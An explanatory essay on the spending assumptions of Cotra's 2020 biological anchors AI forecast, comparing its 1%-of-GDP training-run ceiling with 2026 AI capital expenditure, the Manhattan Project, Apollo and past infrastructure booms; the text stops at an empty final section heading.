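# AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP, measured against the spending ceiling in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

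## The forecasting model, the spending terms and the size of the economy

The biological anchors model is a forecast of when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. The model is named after the biological quantities, chiefly the activity of the human brain, that Cotra used to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. The forecast date is the year in which somebody could pay for that computation, so Cotra also had to estimate how much somebody would spend. She assumed that spending on the largest single training run (the long computation that turns data into a finished AI model) could grow quickly until it reached 1% of the GDP, or yearly output,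 of the largest national economy, and then only as fast as that economy.

Companies' annual investment in AI has already passed 1% of GDP. In 2026 the largest US technology companies are putting more than 2% of US GDP into capital projects, most of them for AI, whereas Cotra's schedule had nobody near the ceiling before about 2040. But Cotra's 1% refers to what one actor spends on one training run, while the 2% covers a year's purchases by several companies, including equipment that will serve many models and customers for years. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show by itself that spending has reached the forecast's ceiling well over a decade early. The largest individual training runs are still estimated to have cost a small fraction of 1% of GDP.

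### How the model works

Cotra told Daniel Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, that AI would be "transformative" if it made the economy grow ten times faster than it does today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition doesn't specify what the software would look like. To estimate a cost, Cotra pictured one trained model, copied and put to work everywhere, and used the year in which training it becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year in which transformative AI arrives.

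The calculation compares the computation required with the computation affordable. The unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

Cotra based the requirement on the brain, using a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger. She reasoned that human designs, such as cameras, tend to fall short of evolved ones, such as eyes, by a factor of about 100, and reduced this to ten because the model need not do everything a brain does.

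Training such a model means running it on around 10¹³ examples in the median case, and the total computation depends heavily on how long each example lasts. If the model can learn from a second's worth of work, as when a language model predicts the next word, the total is very roughly 10³¹ FLOP. If each example takes months or years, as it might for scientific research, the total is nearer 10³⁸ FLOP. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, reports that technical reviewers thought this the most contentious part of the analysis.

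Cotra put 65% of the weight on these brain-sized models. Another 25% went to three other anchors: the information in the human genome, the computation a brain performs over 32 years of life (about 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments), and the computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹). The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these routes would work. The combined estimate spans some 22 orders of magnitude and applies only to the algorithms of 2020. Because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years until it had fallen by one to five orders of magnitude.

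The amount of compute an actor can buy for a training run is the money it spends multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected better hardware to double FLOP per dollar every two and a half years. The spending term, *willingness to spend*, is the most that any actor would put into one training run in a given year. She set it at $1 billion for 2025 and had it double about every two years until it reached the *spending ceiling* of 1% of GDP. The year it reaches the ceiling is the *saturation date*.

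Put together, for any year *y*:

> probability = Pr( *R* ÷ *A*(*y*) ≤ *S*(*y*) × *H*(*y*) )

*R* is the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms, *A* is the factor by which algorithms have improved since then, *S* is the willingness to spend in dollars, and *H* is the FLOP per dollar. Cotra gave *S* and *H* a single value for each year, so the probabilities include a great deal of uncertainty about the FLOP required but none about spending or FLOP per dollar. An error in the spending schedule therefore shifts the whole probability curve.

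Cotra put the training of AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, at about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two doublings of hardware performance raise that to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025, when $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improve fourfold over the same five years, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 methods. The low end of the brain-sized range, 10³¹, is still about 6,000 times larger. The gap was far greater for the harder tasks, for which Karnofsky put the price of a training run in 2021 at about a million trillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world.

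More money, cheaper computation and better algorithms all help close that distance. Their effects multiply, so their annual doublings can be added. Spending contributes half a doubling a year, hardware 0.4, and algorithms about 0.4 if the requirement halves every two and a half years. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, with spending responsible for nearly two-fifths of it. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only with the economy, which Cotra assumed would expand by 3% a year. Its contribution then drops to about 0.04 doublings a year, and the combined pace falls by roughly a third. If spending reaches the ceiling early, far more money has arrived sooner than Cotra expected, but spending can then add little further growth.

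The model's median year for affordability is 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 as her median for the arrival of transformative AI, and thought a reasonable person could defend a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra told Filan that affordability is only a proxy for arrival. Transformative AI could come sooner if a collection of specialised systems did the job before any single model could, or later if developers had enough computation but lacked suitable data or training environments. She thought such possibilities added considerable uncertainty, though less than the model already contained.

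### What the money terms mean

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of AI chips in January 2026, and the chips have a useful life of 1,000 days. The company uses them for 100 days on a single training run, which produces a model it can release.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets, including chips, servers, and the buildings and power equipment around them. The capex here is $10 billion, and all of it counts in the period of purchase, even though the chips will keep working into 2028.

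The 100-day computation is the *final training run*. Its *amortised cost* is the chips' price multiplied by the fraction of their life that the run used. The run used a tenth of their life, so it cost a tenth of their price, or $1 billion, before electricity. This figure depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. If they last 2,000 days instead of 1,000, the amortised cost is $500 million, even though the run and the price of the chips are the same.

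If the experiments and failed runs before the final run took another 300 days on the same chips, at a cost of $3 billion, and the researchers cost $1 billion, the *all-in project cost* would be $5 billion, five times the cost of the final run. In 2020 Cotra thought that real projects cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final runs, and expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became expensive enough for developers to economise on everything else. In her forecast, willingness to spend refers only to the final run.

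That accounts for 400 of the 1,000 days. The other 600 might go to answering customers' questions or training the next model, so their cost isn't part of the cost of this model.

*Operating cash flow* is the cash that a company's business brings in before it pays for investment. If the company's operating cash flow was $12 billion in 2026, it could pay for the chips from its own earnings and have $2 billion left, which is its *free cash flow*. If it was $8 billion, the company had to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

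The capex in this example is about 0.03% of US GDP in 2026, the all-in project cost is half of that, and the final training run is 0.003%. The same purchase can therefore give percentages that differ by a factor of ten. The gap widens when the capex figure covers all the *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). A laboratory that rents a cloud company's chips to train its model may have very little capex of its own, because the chips appear in the cloud company's accounts.

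### The size of the economy

*Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines GDP as the market value of the goods and services produced by labour and property located in a country. The model's spending ceiling refers to *frontier GDP*, the output of the largest national economy, which in practice means the United States.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates GDP every quarter and reports it at an annual rate, meaning what the economy would produce in a year at that quarter's pace. A year's GDP is therefore the average of its four quarterly figures. The averages below use quarterly figures from Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data vendor's copy of the official series. They are nominal, meaning not adjusted for inflation.

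| Year | Nominal US GDP | 1% of GDP | Price level (2020 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $21.38 trillion | $214 billion | 1.00 |
| 2023 | $27.83 trillion | $278 billion | 1.16 |
| 2024 | $29.38 trillion | $294 billion | 1.19 |
| 2025 | $30.86 trillion | $309 billion | 1.22 |
| 2026 (first three quarters) | $32.49 trillion | $325 billion | 1.26 |

The 2026 row is provisional. It uses the BEA's first estimate of third-quarter GDP, $33.010 trillion, which also appears in *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), from the Republican staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. On 25 November, the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the quarter's annual rate of nominal growth from 5.6% to 6.2%. This adds about $46 billion to the quarter's GDP but leaves 1% of GDP at $325 billion. Including the fourth quarter will probably raise that 1% figure by about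 $2 billion.

Older tables differ slightly because BEA (2026) revised its estimates in September 2026 for every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. Before the revision, FRED's figure for 2025 was $30.76 trillion, about 0.3% lower than the one above. That difference is too small to affect any argument about the ceiling. The 2020 row needs more care because output fell during the pandemic, from $21.75 trillion in the first quarter to $19.96 trillion in the second.

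Cotra stated the model's sums in 2020 dollars, so they need adjusting for inflation. Dividing nominal GDP by real GDP, which values the same output at 2017 prices, gives the price level relative to 2017. For 2020, FRED gives nominal GDP of $21,354 billion, and its *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)* gives $20,268 billion on the same data date, so prices were 1.054 times their 2017 level. For the first three quarters of 2026, with real figures from Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, the ratio is about 1.33. Prices therefore rose by about 26% between 2020 and 2026, and $1 billion in the model's dollars is $1.26 billion in 2026 dollars. The $1 billion run that Cotra projected for 2025 would have cost $1.22 billion in 2025 dollars.

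This measure covers the prices of everything the country produces. It is the right choice for the model because Cotra already counts the falling price of computation in the FLOP-per-dollar term, so using an index of chip prices instead would count the same improvement twice.

A percentage of GDP needs no adjustment if the spending and the GDP are from the same year. Mixing years can distort the percentage substantially. For example, $325 billion is 1% of 2026 GDP but 1.5% of 2020 GDP.

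In 2020 dollars, 1% of GDP in 2026 is about $257 billion. If the economy had grown by 3% a year from 2020, as Cotra assumed, the figure would have been $255 billion. GDP, which sets the ceiling, has therefore grown almost exactly as forecast, helped somewhat by the low pandemic base. Her schedule for spending on a single training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, which gives about $1.4 billion for 2026. 1% of GDP spent on one run this year would be about 180 times that amount.

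## How the 2020 model set its spending schedule and one-percent ceiling

Cotra based the rise in spending to $1 billion by 2025 on the recent trend, and the doubling every two years after that on an estimate of what a large technology company could raise. The ceiling comes from what governments have spent on national projects, so the likely payer changes from a company to a government partway through the forecast. Amounts below are in 2020 dollars unless a year is given.

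### From $1 million to $1 billion

AlphaStar, at about $1 million, was the most expensive training run Cotra knew of in a published paper. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the draft's passages on spending, in which Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run, perhaps for a language model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, was two to eight times the size of AlphaStar and had cost $2–8 million. She also thought it quite likely that somebody would finish a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021.

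Going from $1 million to $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, one every six months. Cotra gives this pace and considered it consistent with the recent growth in spending and with the resources of companies like Google. If the true starting point was the unpublished $2–8 million, spending would need to double only seven to nine times, or once every seven to nine months.

The forecast's milestones allow for some slowing in spending growth. A company that spent $80 million on a training run at the end of 2021 and kept doubling that amount every six months would have reached $1 billion in late 2023, but the forecast puts that figure in 2025.

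Cotra expected excitement about deep learning to lead several companies to fund training runs costing a few hundred million dollars, based on promising research results and despite little revenue. A $1 billion run would cost more than that, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million.

### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra expected growth in training spending to slow after 2025. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, quotes her explanation that beyond $1 billion, even very well-resourced laboratories would find it noticeably harder to raise money and to justify spending it. Spending growth in her model therefore drops from a factor of four a year to about 1.4. Without this slowdown, a run that doubled in cost every six months from 2025 would reach 1%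 of GDP in 2029, and the ceiling would hold spending down throughout the 2030s.

Cotra found the new pace by estimating spending in 2040 and working backwards. She imagined a company that had already spent $1 billion on a training run and now saw a chance of training a transformative model, and asked how much it would be willing and able to spend.

At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra doubted that a company could borrow much more than its market value for one risky venture, but thought it might borrow 10–50% of that value, which would add $100–500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She guessed that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds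 of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

That sum is for the whole project. Cotra expected the total cost to be 2 to 10 times the cost of the final run, so she put the final run at about $100 billion.

An increase from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years is a doubling every 2.26 years, which Cotra rounded to about two. An exact two-year doubling gives $181 billion in 2040, which is probably why some accounts of the forecast put spending on a single training run in the low hundreds of billions. The argument about company finances supports $100 billion, and the extra $81 billion comes from rounding the doubling time.

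The companies' finances do little to explain why this should take until 2040. By Cotra's figures, one of them could have raised between $150 billion and $600 billion in 2020. She expected the willingness to spend to take time, but her estimate of this has little support because it starts from a company that already believes a transformative model is within reach and worth a large part of its assets.

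In a discussion of the draft, Cotra described how one might improve the spending estimates by estimating the surplus a transformative model would create and the share its developer could keep, then working out how much a profit-seeking company should invest. She didn't do that calculation for the forecast, but she guessed that companies were more likely to spend below the profitable amount than above it, because they might run short of capital.

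### The derivation of the ceiling

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so Cotra needed a level at which it would stop doing so. The derivation starts with how much a government will put into one technological project. Large American projects suggested about 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years, or 3% of one year's GDP in total. (By Cotra's count, the Manhattan Project came to 1.7% and the Apollo programme to 3.6%.)

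Cotra then raised the figure, reasoning that transformative AI would probably be worth more than those projects, both economically and strategically. She thought a country might therefore be prepared to spend 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total.

The last step separates the final training run from the rest of the project, which by Denain and Wu's account includes synthetic data and models that developers never release. Cotra took the all-in cost to be five times the cost of the final run, which is near the middle of her range of 2 to 10. One fifth of 5% is 1%:

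> ceiling on the final run = yearly share of GDP × years ÷ (all-in cost ÷ final run cost) = 1% × 5 ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP

The two fives are unrelated, since one is a number of years and the other is a cost ratio, but they happen to cancel. The derivation therefore uses "1% of GDP" for both a project's yearly budget and the cost of a single computation.

The ceiling is sensitive to both judgements. If the megaproject figure stayed at 3% of GDP, the ceiling would be 0.6%, so Cotra's adjustment for the greater value of AI raises it by two-thirds, to 1%. No precedent directly supports that adjustment, and the resulting megaproject figure of 5% is higher than the share of GDP spent on either project she cites.

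The ratio of total spending to the cost of the final training run matters more. If total spending is 5% of GDP, a ratio of 10 leaves 0.5% of GDP for the final run, and a ratio of 2 leaves 2.5%. If developers get better at avoiding failed runs and wasted experiments, the maximum they could spend on the final run therefore rises, even if the country's total spending stays the same.

Cotra applied the one-percent ceiling to the largest national economy rather than the world economy because there were more reference points for national projects and she expected global cooperation to be weaker. She assumed the national economy would grow 3% a year, which is close to the US average over recent decades.

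### One run and one year of a project

The ceiling limits what one actor pays for one final training run to 1% of GDP. The corresponding yearly figure is the whole project's budget, which is also 1% of GDP in each of five years.

In 2026, 1% of US GDP is $325 billion in current dollars. A project at Cotra's limit would spend $325 billion a year for five years, or about $1.6 trillion in total. The final run would cost $325 billion, and the other $1.3 trillion would go to experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

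Suppose instead that four companies each spend 0.25% of GDP on AI this year. Together they spend 1%, but even if each company puts every dollar towards a single future AI model, its project is at only a quarter of the yearly rate that matches the ceiling. If half of the money buys equipment for answering customers' questions, each project is at an eighth of that rate. The 2020 model doesn't limit what all companies spend together, so a combined total of 1% doesn't violate its assumptions.

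According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that hardware lasts two years. A 100-day training run uses up about 14% of that life. For the run's share of the chips' price to equal 1% of GDP, the chips must have cost about 7% of GDP, more than the project's entire five-year budget.

A training run at the 1% ceiling would therefore have to last much longer than 100 days, or use chips that others had helped pay for and would keep using afterwards. Buying those chips over two years would take more than 3.5% of GDP a year for the chips alone. If one short run cost 1% of a country's GDP, the country's total AI investment would probably be several times that.

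### When spending reaches the ceiling

In the base year 2020, 1% of US GDP was $214 billion. With growth of 3% a year it is $248 billion in 2025, when Cotra's schedule has the largest run at $1 billion. Spending has to grow by a factor of 248 just to reach the 2025 level of the ceiling, and the ceiling keeps rising in the meantime. The saturation date *y* is the solution of:

> $1 billion × 2^((*y* − 2025) ÷ 2) = $248 billion × 1.03^(*y* − 2025)

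In natural logarithms, spending grows by 0.347 a year and the ceiling by 0.030, so the gap between them narrows by 0.317 a year. The initial gap is ln 248, or 5.51. Dividing 5.51 by 0.317 gives 17.4 years, so spending reaches the ceiling in 2042. A single run would then cost about $415 billion, and the project around it about $2.1 trillion.

Epoch AI uses a simpler formula that fixes the ceiling at $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Under Cotra's schedule, spending would reach that ceiling in late 2040. Most of the difference from Cotra's own date comes from economic growth, which raises her ceiling over time.

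The table shows the schedule at both of the doubling times that people attribute to Cotra.

| Year | Largest run, two-year doubling | Largest run, 2.5-year doubling | 1% of GDP | Two-year schedule as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $248 billion | 0.004% |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $255 billion | 0.006% |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $287 billion | 0.02% |
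| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $333 billion | 0.10% |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $64 billion | $386 billion | 0.47% |

For most of the period, spending is too far below the ceiling to be constrained by it. Even in 2035 the largest run costs only about a tenth of the ceiling, and more than half of the remaining dollar gap closes after 2040. For comparison with present-day estimates, the 2026 entry of $1.4 billion is about $1.8 billion in 2026 dollars.

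### The 2.5-year doubling time

Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years from 2025 onwards. According to Hadshar, Cotra arrived at two years for 2025–2040, then assumed slower growth as spending approached the ceiling. Epoch AI noticed that the draft has two years while Cotra's spreadsheet has 2.5, and suspected that she had changed the spreadsheet later.

Gradual slowing is a reasonable but partial explanation for why Cotra's spending curve reaches the ceiling after 2042. That date is where two straight lines on a logarithmic chart would cross, one growing 41% a year and the other 3%. Cotra's curve bends gradually from the faster rate to the slower one, starting before the lines cross, so its average doubling time over the whole approach is longer than its doubling time at the beginning.

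The spreadsheet label doesn't fit so well. Hadshar reports that it describes the number as the doubling time at the start of the period. Taken literally, 2.5 years would be the pace before any slowing. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that it made sense to use the figure from 2025 onwards, but her agreement doesn't establish where the figure came from. It may be relevant that her own endpoints imply 2.26 years, about midway between the two doubling times.

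A constant doubling time of 2.5 years moves the saturation date from 2042 to 2047. It also puts the largest run in 2040 at $64 billion, short of the $100 billion that Cotra derived from company finances. A doubling time of 2.26 years reproduces the $100 billion and gives a saturation date of about 2045. The 2020 draft uses two years, so 2042 is the natural date for the 2020 forecast, though a date a few years later would be consistent with the same reasoning.

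Errors in the other inputs move the saturation date by similar amounts. On the two-year schedule, doubling the ceiling delays saturation by 2.2 years, and halving it brings saturation forward by as much. Changing the cost ratio from 10 to 2 changes the ceiling by a factor of five but moves the date only from 2040 to 2045. Starting from Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million in 2025 gives 2046. Because spending grows exponentially, even a large error in the ceiling moves the date by only a few years, whereas adding half a year to the doubling time delays it by five.

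### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, admired the draft and adopted its forecast with some changes. But he objected in 2020 that its spending figures were closer to the most people might conceivably spend than to a prediction of what they would spend.

Shah used Google as an example. If the whole project costs ten times as much as the final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 means a $10 billion project. Google's research and development budget was $26 billion a year, so the project would take nearly 40% of one year's budget, or about 10% of the budget over four years. It would also take about 2% of Google's total spending over those four years. Shah found this remarkably high for something only five years away. He wouldn't rule it out, but it wasn't his median prediction.

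Shah's arithmetic depends heavily on the factor of ten. With the ratio of five that Cotra used for the ceiling, the project costs $5 billion, about 5% of the four-year research budget. With a ratio of two, it costs 2% of that budget, which a company could easily decide to spend on its most promising line of research. Shah also kept Google's budget at its existing size, and the project would take a smaller share of a growing company's budget.

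However, Cotra thought the ratio was still between 10 and 100 in 2020, so 10 was already a generous assumption for a project due to finish in 2025. At a ratio of 100, the project would have used nearly all of Google's research budget for four years.

The objection seems stronger for the later part of the schedule than for 2025. Cotra based the $100 billion run in 2040 on what a company could raise if it wanted to, and the ceiling on the scale of exceptional national efforts, adjusted upwards. Both figures estimate capacity to spend, which is appropriate in one sense because willingness to spend is by definition a maximum. But the forecast date depends on somebody actually paying, and if nobody is likely to spend that much, the model will tend to make training affordable too early.

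Shah's own median for transformative AI was about 2055. That date doesn't show the effect of lower spending alone, because he also changed the weights on the biological anchors, partly in ways that made the date earlier.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, is more favourable to Cotra on this point. It finds that her growth rate for spending was close to what happened, and attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithms improving much faster than she expected. However, it defines willingness to spend as what companies will pay for AI chips and data centres. This is broader than the cost of a final training run, so a good match on that measure doesn't resolve Shah's doubts about whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025.

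## Evidence from past megaprojects and infrastructure booms

Cotra's ceiling is based on government projects that each had a single payer. Railways and other investment booms cost far more, but many companies and investors split the cost, each seeking its own return. A boom is therefore evidence of how much an economy will invest in a technology, whereas the ceiling is an estimate of the most one payer would spend on one training run.

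### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

According to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 and took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending in its peak year. US GDP averaged about $210 billion over those five years, so the whole project cost about 1% of one year's output, compared with Cotra's figure of 1.7%.

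The investor Tunguz lists the Manhattan Project's peak spending as 0.9% of GDP, in 1945. That is about $2 billion, nearly the cost of the entire project, so the figure appears to be the total cost divided by one year's GDP. It roughly confirms the 1% figure.

Apollo was slower and more expensive. By Stine's account, it ran for 14 fiscal years, from 1960 to 1973, and cost $19.4 billion. Its share of GDP also peaked at 0.4%, in the 1966 fiscal year, when it received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion. That implies a share of about 0.6% for the whole agency. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's peak at 0.8%, the figure people often quote for Apollo. This is roughly twice Apollo's own share, because NASA also paid for other work.

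Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the program's cost at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead, or $28.0 billion with the Gemini flights and robotic lunar missions. The paper also scales these costs by their share of GDP, which makes Apollo equivalent to $641 billion in 2019, or about 3% of that year's output.

| Project | Duration | Cost at the time | Peak year, share of GDP | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
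|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 years | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | about 1% |
| Apollo, Stine's figure | 14 years | $19.4 billion | 0.4% | about 2.2% |
| Apollo, Dreier's figure | 14 years | $25.8 billion | 0.4% | about 3.0% |
| Apollo, Gemini and robotic missions | 14 years | $28.0 billion | not separately known | about 3.3% |

If Cotra had kept the final training run at one fifth of project spending but set that spending at the Manhattan Project's total of 1% of GDP, the ceiling would be 0.2% of GDP, or $65 billion in 2026. Using the broadest count of spending on the lunar effort instead, the ceiling would be about 0.65%, or $210 billion. On Cotra's spending schedule, these lower ceilings would move the saturation date from 2042 to between 2037 and 2041.

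However, what a project cost isn't necessarily the most its payer would have paid. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Congressional leaders later gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", while knowing almost nothing about the work. The project ended because it had produced a bomb. At the time, the government was spending a hundred times as much on everything else, and the project's officials could probably have got more money if they had needed it. That gives some support to Cotra's adjustment from 0.75% to 1% of GDP a year.

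Some evidence also supports a downward adjustment. Even Apollo, which succeeded and had a famous deadline, reached its peak funding three years before the first landing. Stine's third case, federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s, never exceeded 0.1% of GDP in a year, despite energy's importance to the economy. Stine notes that the programme had several conflicting goals and that its products had to succeed commercially. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one concrete goal, and the government was the customer.

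An AI project could resemble either case. Companies are already selling AI, which makes it look more like energy research. But Berg and Ho note that in November 2024 a US congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Such a program would have a single payer and a strategic rival.

Berg and Ho also worked out what such a project could buy. They assumed it would spend 0.8% of GDP, about $244 billion, in each of three years, with 80% going to hardware, and then use all the chips for 100 days. That would be enough for a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP. The hardware would cost about $586 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. If the chips lasted four years, the run would use about 7% of their life, so its amortised cost would be $40 billion, or 0.13% of GDP. With Cotra's two-year life, it would be 0.26%. A government could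 therefore match NASA's peak share of GDP for three years, and the amortised cost of the training run would be about a quarter of the ceiling or less.

### The investment booms

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a September draft for a Brookings Institution conference, compares AI investment with investment in earlier American infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the US will invest $10.3 trillion in data centres, power and computing equipment from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than he finds for canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

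He gave averages for all five in an October interview with Brookings, which appears in Chinese in 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*. The more exact figures for railways and telecommunications below come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The table also shows the averages in Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft of the same paper and some peak-year estimates by other people.

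| Boom | September paper and interview, yearly average | March draft, yearly average | Peak year, other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% | – | – |
| Railways | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) | about 6% (around 1870) |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Highways | 1.1% (1950s) | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 2.0% (1964) |
| Telecommunications | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.2–1.5% (around 2000) |
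| AI, projected | 3.63% (2025–2032) | 2.8% (eight years) | – |

Between the two drafts, six months apart, the estimate for electrification fell by more than half and the estimate for telecommunications rose by more than a third, although the dates for telecommunications stayed the same. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in the interview that the estimates don't all use the same basis and that he was not aiming for false precision. AI ranks first in both drafts, but its lead over railways grew from about 17% to 62%. According to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026), he told reporters that the AI buildout was 50% larger than the railway one.

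The AI figure is also a projection, whereas the others describe booms that have finished. In Van Nieuwerburgh's central case, US data centres with a capacity of 183 gigawatts come into operation by 2032, another 117 gigawatts follow later, and developers never complete a further 227 gigawatts. Economic growth has little effect on the result. He says the average would still be about 3% even if real GDP grew by 4% a year. The number of data centres companies build matters much more. A slump in 2029 would pull the average down, as the slumps between 1870 and 1890 pulled down the railway average.

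Goldman Sachs seems much less worried about similar investment. Its *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, considers this consistent with earlier general-purpose technologies, for which investment peaked at 2–5% of GDP.

Much of the disagreement arises because Van Nieuwerburgh compares a projected average with past averages, while Briggs compares forecasts for particular years with past peaks. An investment rate of 2.8% is higher than the railway average but less than half the highest estimate for the railway peak.

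Goldman and Van Nieuwerburgh also expect different amounts of spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at 1.2% of US GDP in 2025. If investment starts there and follows Goldman's path to 2028, it would have to average about 5.2% of GDP from 2029 to 2032 to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. This is only a rough check because the definitions differ, but it suggests that his central case requires several years at or above the top of Goldman's historical range.

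### Why railway figures range from 2% to 6%

Cited figures for spending during the railway boom range from 2% to 6% of GDP. *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (Ahamed, 2026) uses 2–3% for the 1870s, while Tunguz gives 6.0% for 1870.

Most of this gap comes from comparing an average with a peak. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the journalist Justin Fox rebuilt the series from Melville Ulmer's 1960 history of investment in transport and utilities. Railway investment averaged 2.4% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s, but it came close to 6% near the start of that period and fell to 0.3% in the depression after 1893. Comparing AI spending with the early peak rather than the average therefore makes it look much smaller.

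Railway investment can also be measured gross or net. Gross investment counts all of the railways' capital spending, while net investment subtracts the wear on what they already had. If, for example, the existing railways were worth 30% of GDP and wore out at 3% a year, replacing the worn-out part would take 0.9% of GDP, so gross investment of 2.4% of GDP would be net investment of only 1.5%. AI capital expenditure is a gross figure, so it should be compared with gross railway investment.

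Official US GDP figures begin in 1929. Economic historians have reconstructed GDP for earlier years from censuses and other partial records, so those estimates are uncertain. If true GDP in 1870 was 20% higher than the reconstruction, railway spending estimated at 6% of GDP was actually 5%.

Van Nieuwerburgh says that his railway data exclude locomotives and rolling stock, so the figure is probably somewhat low. This makes the comparison with AI uneven, because his AI figure includes computing equipment, which makes up about two-thirds of the cost he gives for an AI data centre. Without it, the buildings and power supply come to about 1.2% of GDP a year, roughly half the railway figure. Leaving out either the chips or the trains is a strange way to measure the investment, and the ranking of AI against railways depends partly on leaving out only the trains.

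The size of the late-1990s boom also depends on what is counted. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of telecommunications investment at about 1.5% of GDP. Fox's broader measure, which covers all information-processing equipment and software, reached 4.6% at the end of 2000. Comparing today's spending with the broader measure would require counting ordinary computers and software as well as AI.

### What a ceiling based on booms would look like

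If Cotra had based her ceiling on investment booms, using Goldman's range of 2–5% of GDP a year and keeping her five-year period and cost ratio of five, she would have capped a single training run at 2–5% of GDP, or $650 billion to $1.6 trillion in 2026. Even a 5% cap would delay saturation only from 2042 to 2047.

Using the full length of a boom gives an even higher number. Railway investment of 2.24% of GDP a year for 21 years adds up to 47% of a year's GDP, and a fifth of that is 9.4%, or about $3 trillion for one training run. This would be hard to defend as an estimate of willingness to spend, because railways could sell tickets on the first stretch of track while building the next, so investors didn't have to fund two decades of construction before seeing any return.

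If five companies of equal size share a boom's investment of 2–5% of GDP, the ceiling for each is 0.4–1% of GDP a year. If half of each company's money goes to serving customers, the ceiling falls to 0.2–0.5%. This is about the same as the range implied by the Manhattan Project and Apollo, even though total investment in a boom is several times larger than spending on either project.

Highways are a partial exception. The federal government paid about 90% of the cost of the interstate system, so a single payer has supported a very long infrastructure programme. But that programme consisted of thousands of separate roads that drivers could use as they opened, whereas a training run produces nothing to sell until there is a model that works.

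Investment booms would matter more to the spending ceiling if somebody could take control of most of the equipment. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American computing resources under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computation. Private investors would have paid for most of the chips, so a government could carry out a much larger training run than it could fund from its own budget.

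### Track lasts longer than chips

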